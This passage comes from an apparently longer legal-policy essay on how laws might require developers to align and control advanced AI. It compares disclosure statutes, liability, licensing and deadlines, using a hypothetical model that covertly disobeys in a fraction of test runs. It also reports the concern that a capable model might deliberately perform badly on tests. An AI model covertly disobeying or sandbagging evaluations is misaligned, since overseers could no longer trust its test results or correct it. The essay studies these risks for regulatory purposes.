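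The words "comply with" still make it illegal for a company to break its published promises. But a company can revise its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. It also has a reason to promise little, since each ambitious commitment is another one it could breach. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million for each violation, a small fraction of what the example developer would spend on its further measure.

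The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further and would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed that prohibition and brought the Act close to California's. It requires developers to publish a framework and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Like SB 53, it leaves the content of the framework mainly to the developer.

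Disclosure alone requires outsiders to trust a company's account of itself. The audits under Illinois SB 315 address this weakness, but how much they achieve depends on the standard the auditor applies. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework can find violations but cannot object that the framework is too weak.

Suppose the example developer operates in California and publishes a framework that allows covert disobedience in up to 1% of test runs. Its model covertly disobeys in 0.5% of runs, so it meets that limit. If the company follows the rest of its framework and reports honestly, SB 53 gives the state no ground to demand the £200 million measure. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that releasing the model without the measure was unreasonable, and the company's 1% limit would have been only one piece of evidence. Victims can still make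 that argument under ordinary negligence law, because complying with a statute does not normally prove that a company took reasonable care. However, they can usually make it only after the disaster.

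## Four legal answers when no method is good enough

When the best known measure still leaves too much risk, a legislature has four options. It can let the company proceed once it has taken that measure, or stop it until the risk is acceptable. It can let the company proceed and make it pay for any harm. Or it can let the company proceed but require it to develop a better measure by a set date.

| Answer | Law behind it | Verdict on the example developer |
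|---|---|---|
| Proceed after doing the best known | Britain's "reasonably practicable" duty; best available techniques (BAT) | It may release its model. In Britain it owes the £200 million measure only if the yearly chance of disaster is at least about 1 in 500. Under BAT it owes the measure only if the sector can already use it at full scale and bearable cost. |
| Stop until the risk is acceptable | Section 7 of Germany's Atomic Energy Act; Measure 4.2 of the EU's Code of Practice | No general release, even with the measure, because nobody can show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Restricted use is possible. Under the Code, the company judges this itself. |
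| Proceed and pay | EU product liability; American strict liability for dangerous activities | It may release its model but owes compensation after a disaster, whether or not it took the measure. |
| Proceed and develop something better by a set date | The 1970 American limits on car exhaust | It may release its model now, but must meet a stricter limit on covert disobedience by the deadline or withdraw the model. |

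Legislatures can combine these answers. For example, an American nuclear plant needs a licence, and its operator is also liable for accidents. But opponents of any legal duty to align AI can use the lack of a good method to argue against all four.

### "The duty is empty"

1. A duty of effort covers only measures that are possible.
2. No possible measure makes an advanced model safe enough.
3. The duty therefore achieves nothing that matters.

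BAT and the Code's "state of the art" cover only methods that someone has already made to work. The British duty is broader because it applies to how an employer conducts its whole undertaking. Not carrying out an activity can therefore count as a measure, although courts have been slow to require this.

A company can limit who uses its model, what the model can reach and how capable a model it builds, so the lack of a good enough training method doesn't mean that no possible measure is enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists several cautious ways to release a model, including releasing it gradually, restricting access, and keeping it on the developer's own computers while customers send requests to it. The model would be just as likely to disobey, but its disobedience could do less damage and the developer could stop it sooner.

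Restricting release does not address use inside the company. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know little about how they make that decision.

Even if no possible method were good enough, the duty would still be useful. If the example developer's improvement from 10% to 0.5% held in ordinary use, a law that made a careless rival match it would prevent 95,000 disobedient acts in every million tasks. The argument still shows that the duty needs a separate limit on risk.

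### "A ban under another name"

1. A rule that allows an activity only on a condition bans the activity if nobody can meet the condition.
2. No developer can show that the risk from an advanced model is acceptable.
3. A ban is legitimate only if the legislature openly chooses it.
4. A rule to stop until the risk is acceptable is therefore an illegitimate ban.

British factory law once effectively prohibited a grindstone. In November 1951 a fitter named Frost was grinding a small piece of metal at a steelworks near Chester when the wheel caught his thumb. The Factories Act 1937 required employers to fence every dangerous part of a machine securely, but six or seven inches of the wheel were exposed so that people could use it. The trial judge dismissed Frost's claim, observing that a fully covered wheel would be "no use as a machine". The Court of Appeal reversed his decision by a majority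 in *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* (1954). Lord Justice Somervell dissented because he thought Parliament could not have meant to prohibit grindstones.

In *John Summers & Sons Ld. v Frost* (1955), the employer appealed to the House of Lords and lost. The headnote includes the words "Compliance with Act rendering machine unusable", and LawTeacher's *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* describes the fencing duty as absolute. Courts may therefore enforce a safety condition even if it rules out the activity as currently practised.

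An exemption can soften such a rule. *The Factories Act, 1961, Section 14(2)*, the UK Parliament's record of a 1963 debate, describes a ministerial power to lift certain requirements for transmission machinery (the parts that carry power to other machines) if they were impracticable. Lord Shepherd thought that a similar power over other machines might have avoided much of the trouble in the courts. For AI, an exemption would be dangerous, because a minister under commercial pressure could exempt the models for which the rule mattered most.

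No developer can show an acceptable risk for general release, but some probably can for use on isolated computers, so a rule to stop would leave some uses open. The rule would also no longer prevent release once a developer showed that the risk was acceptable. This gives developers a reason to look for a solution, though it would matter little if nobody expected to find one for decades.

The best part of the argument is the demand that a legislature be open about its intention to ban something. Somervell objected that Parliament had never said it wanted to outlaw grindstones, and in Kalkar the German court reserved essential decisions for the legislature. A legislature could meet this demand by stating in the statute that the regulator must refuse every applicant if none qualifies.

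Some people would welcome a rule that amounted to a ban. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with today's understanding.

### "Nobody may be punished for failing to do the impossible"

1. The law should not punish people for failing to do what they cannot do.
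2. Nobody can reliably align an advanced model.
3. A duty to align would therefore punish developers unfairly.

The principle that law should not require the impossible is well established. In *The Morality of Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed requiring the impossible as one of eight ways to fail to make law. He also thought strict liability demands the impossible.

Gardner (2014), in *Some Rule-of-Law Anxieties about Strict Liability in Private Law*, replies that strict liability is rarely impossible to avoid. For example, someone whose explosives cause a fatal blast could have bought less dynamite. Their real complaint is that, once they chose to go ahead, no precaution could guarantee that they would stay within the law. Gardner gives this complaint more weight in criminal law than in civil law, where the loss has already happened and the victim must bear it if the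 defendant does not. A criminal sentence does not shift a loss in this way, and the offender cannot insure against it.

This distinction affects how an offence should be worded. If a statute made it a crime for a developer's model to disobey covertly, the developer could take every known precaution and still not know whether it would comply with the statute. If the crime were instead releasing a model without approval, the developer would always know whether it had approval. Attaching the duty to the decision to proceed therefore answers both Fuller's objection and Gardner's.

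A Canadian court has applied similar reasoning. The Supreme Court of Yukon's *R. v. Cobalt Construction Inc* (2018) concerned a road builder that had run a site for treating contaminated soil. In February 2016 the environment minister ordered it to submit a detailed closure plan, including soil samples, within 30 days. The ground was frozen, so the company could not take the samples in time, and the trial judge acquitted it because compliance was impossible.

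Justice Veale overturned the acquittal. The company had known about the problem from the start but had never told the department or asked for more time. Veale compared the company to a driver who could have anticipated that the brakes would fail, and who must "either repair the brakes or refrain from driving". The example developer is in a similar position, because it knows that its model sometimes disobeys and nobody is forcing it to launch.

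The defence would be stronger if the government had caused the problem. Veale distinguished a Saskatchewan case in which the law required a tag on each piece of an animal hide, but the company received only one tag for a hide that hunters normally cut in two. Likewise, an AI company could fairly object if a government ordered it to keep a model running and then prosecuted it for the model's disobedience.

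A company can refrain only before it makes certain decisions. Once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it cannot recall the copies. The duty would therefore have to apply to the decision to publish. It would also have to apply to earlier decisions, such as whether to continue training or give the model internet access, because a company may discover the problem only after building the model.

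Because developers can refrain, a penalty would not be for failing to do the impossible. But whether the law should require them to refrain depends on how large the risk is. The law does not prohibit driving, for example, even though anyone can avoid causing a road accident by never driving.

### When nobody can pay

Letting a company proceed but making it pay for any harm avoids much of this argument, because nobody has to decide in advance whether it should stop. American courts have long treated blasting this way. In *Malloy v. Lane Construction Corporation* (1963), a Vermont court reasoned that those who benefit from a dangerous activity should bear the cost of the harm it causes, even when they are not at fault. The company therefore has to count the expected harm when it decides whether to go ahead.

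It is uncertain whether American courts would extend this rule to AI. According to Shavell (2018), they normally apply it only to activities that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even with reasonable care. Using AI is common, but only a few companies build the most capable models, so the result could depend on which activity the court considered. Shavell would abolish the requirement that the activity be uncommon, because exempting common dangerous activities allows more accidents than necessary. English courts have not adopted a separate rule for ultra-hazardous activities.

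A licensing law could also weaken liability by accident. In English law, people generally cannot sue for a nuisance that is the inevitable result of something Parliament has authorised. The House of Lords considered this rule in *Manchester Corporation v Farnworth* (1930), listed among the property cases in *Land* (2018). A statute that licenses advanced models should therefore state that a licence does not remove liability.

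The main weakness is that a company cannot pay more than it has. At £2 million for each life, the example developer's disaster would cause a loss of £20 billion. If the company had £1 billion in assets and insurance, it would bear at most 5% of that. The £200 million measure would reduce its expected payments by at most

½ × *p* × £1 billion = £500 million × *p*

a year, where *p* is the yearly chance of disaster. On that basis, the measure would pay for itself within a year only if *p* were at least 2 in 5. If the company had to bear the whole loss, the figure would be 1 in 50.

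The incentive also stops growing once the harm exceeds the company's assets. A disaster that killed 10 million people would cause £20 trillion of harm, more than any company is worth, but the owners would lose the same £1 billion. If a disaster destroyed the courts or killed everybody, nobody could sue. The company's managers would still have their own reasons to avoid such a disaster, but liability would not give them another.

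Compulsory insurance would increase the money available for compensation. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to the nuclear industry. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't limit the damage an accident can do. They suggest that a liability cap could also encourage AI laboratories to adopt strict safety standards, with a federal body certifying that they had done so. But a cap would reduce what a developer expects to pay, so it would be hard to defend unless the certificate were difficult to obtain. Insurers would struggle to set a premium because there is no relevant historical data on loss of control over AI.

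One nuclear rule would transfer more easily to AI. Kierans and colleagues report that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. Under the same rule, an AI developer would be liable for the harm if thieves stole a poorly protected model and used it in an attack.

### Who bears the uncertainty

Poor test results cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, just as good ones cannot prove that it is aligned. According to Collman and colleagues, a test shows only the minimum a model can do, and a highly capable model might deliberately perform badly. They criticise AI companies for treating test results as a full measure of what a model can do.

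If the law lets a company proceed after doing its best, the public bears the risk of physical harm from any danger the tests missed. Under section 40 of Britain's 1974 Act, the company bears some of the legal uncertainty, because it must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. But a company can prove this and still have released a dangerous model.

Under a rule to stop, uncertainty counts against the company, provided someone else judges the evidence. The Code's Measure 4.2 has a weaker effect because the company can resolve the doubt in its own favour. Caution also harms people who would have benefited from the model, such as patients who might have received a new medicine sooner. They may never know what they lost, and they are harder to identify than the victims of a disaster would be.

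If the law lets the company proceed but makes it pay for any harm, victims are compensated only after they are hurt, and only if the company is solvent. The infected-blood case shows how this rule can help victims, because the blood service was liable even though it had no way to identify the infected units. Families would still have to show that the model caused the deaths, perhaps using records that only the company held.

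Under a deadline, the public bears the uncertainty until the date arrives. After that, the outcome depends on who has to prove that the target is achievable and whether the government is willing to enforce it.

Collman and colleagues would halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. This would put the uncertainty into a single calculation, but it could permit enormous risks if the expected benefits were large. Suppose the example developer's disaster had a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year. The expected loss would be £2 billion, so a model worth £5 billion a year would pass, whereas a fixed limit on risk would stop it.

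### A sample duty

Each answer makes up for a weakness in another, so a legislature could combine them:

1. No developer may train, use or release an advanced model if the yearly chance that it causes a mass-casualty disaster exceeds a limit set by law.
2. Below that limit, the developer must use the most effective methods available to align and control the model, except where the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk removed.
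3. An independent authority must approve each stage in advance. The developer has to prove that it meets the first two requirements.
4. The developer must report failures and test results to the authority, and must reduce the remaining risk by dates that the authority sets.

For a disaster that kills 10,000 people, the limit might be 1 in 1,000,000 a year, which follows from HSE's former guidance on chemical sites. Because nobody can measure such a probability directly, the developer would have to assume that its model will disobey and show that the barriers around it would hold.

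The law would also need a way to identify which models require approval. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes standard risk levels based on the tasks a model can perform, because companies currently rely on vague terms such as "significant uplift". In its example, a model at the third of four levels can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the developer may not deploy it without safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If a model might reach the highest level before its next tests, development must stop until adequate safeguards are in place.

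The limit would be the most expensive part, because the example developer could lose the entire profit from a general release. The developer would object, and so would customers waiting for the product. Critics of numerical limits would call the figure falsely precise. Collman and colleagues would object to counting only the disasters that somebody had thought of. They want companies to estimate total risk, including dangers nobody has identified. They found that none of the five company policies they reviewed stated an acceptable level of remaining risk. NASA, by contrast, often publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds for stopping.

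A limit would also work better if companies could afford to be refused. According to the same essay, Anthropic once promised to manage its finances so that it could pause training, then removed the promise from its policy. A statute could require every developer to keep enough money in reserve to pause. Investors would dislike leaving the money idle, but a company that can survive a refusal has less reason to fight one.

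The duty to use the best methods could cost the example developer £200 million. Small companies would find it harder to bear the computing cost of monitoring like OpenAI's. A laboratory that had developed a better method would object to sharing it with its rivals, so the authority might need the power to make it license the method for a fee.

The independent judge would cost the public less than its opponents might suggest. If the authority employed 200 people at £200,000 each, it would spend £40 million a year, a fifth of what the example developer's further measure costs. Companies would worry more about delay and leaks of trade secrets. Ayobami accepts that laboratories understand their models better than regulators do, so he proposes that laboratories hire government-accredited auditors, whose reports the regulator would review. But an auditor that depends on a company for its next contract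 has a reason to be lenient, so it would be safer for the authority to choose the auditor and bill the company.

Kierans and colleagues argue that outside checking has not held back innovation in aviation software. But that software must be traceable throughout its development, and nobody can trace a neural network's behaviour in the same way. An AI auditor would have to rely more on experiments and on inspecting the barriers around the model.

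Reporting would take little staff time, but companies would fear that their reports could help hackers or become evidence in lawsuits. The authority could keep technical details confidential and still use them to warn other developers. Deadlines would need a more believable penalty than closure. If a developer missed a deadline, the authority could withdraw one permission, such as the right to let its model act on the open internet without supervision. The authority should also measure progress with tests the developer has not seen.

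Of the recent proposals, Ayobami's is the closest to the sample duty, since it includes an independent oversight body, mandatory reporting and possibly licences before deployment. But it would let a developer stop once it reached the required risk level, whereas the sample duty would require it to keep improving. The EU's 2025 Code covers much of the first two parts of the sample duty and leaves the company to judge its own compliance. Ziosi and colleagues offer no solution of their own, but they describe the same basic sequence, in which a developer adds safeguards until the risk is acceptable and, if that fails, halts deployment or recalls the model. They also question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast. That doubt applies to the sample duty too, since the authority would depend on safety cases.

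Under the sample duty, the example developer could not release its model to the public, even with the £200 million measure. It might get approval to use the model on isolated computers if it showed that the risk there was below 1 in 1,000,000. The cost test would then not require it to spend more than about £100,000 on a measure that halved the risk, so it could refuse the £200 million one. Its only reasons to pay for that measure would be the deadlines or the hope of wider approval.
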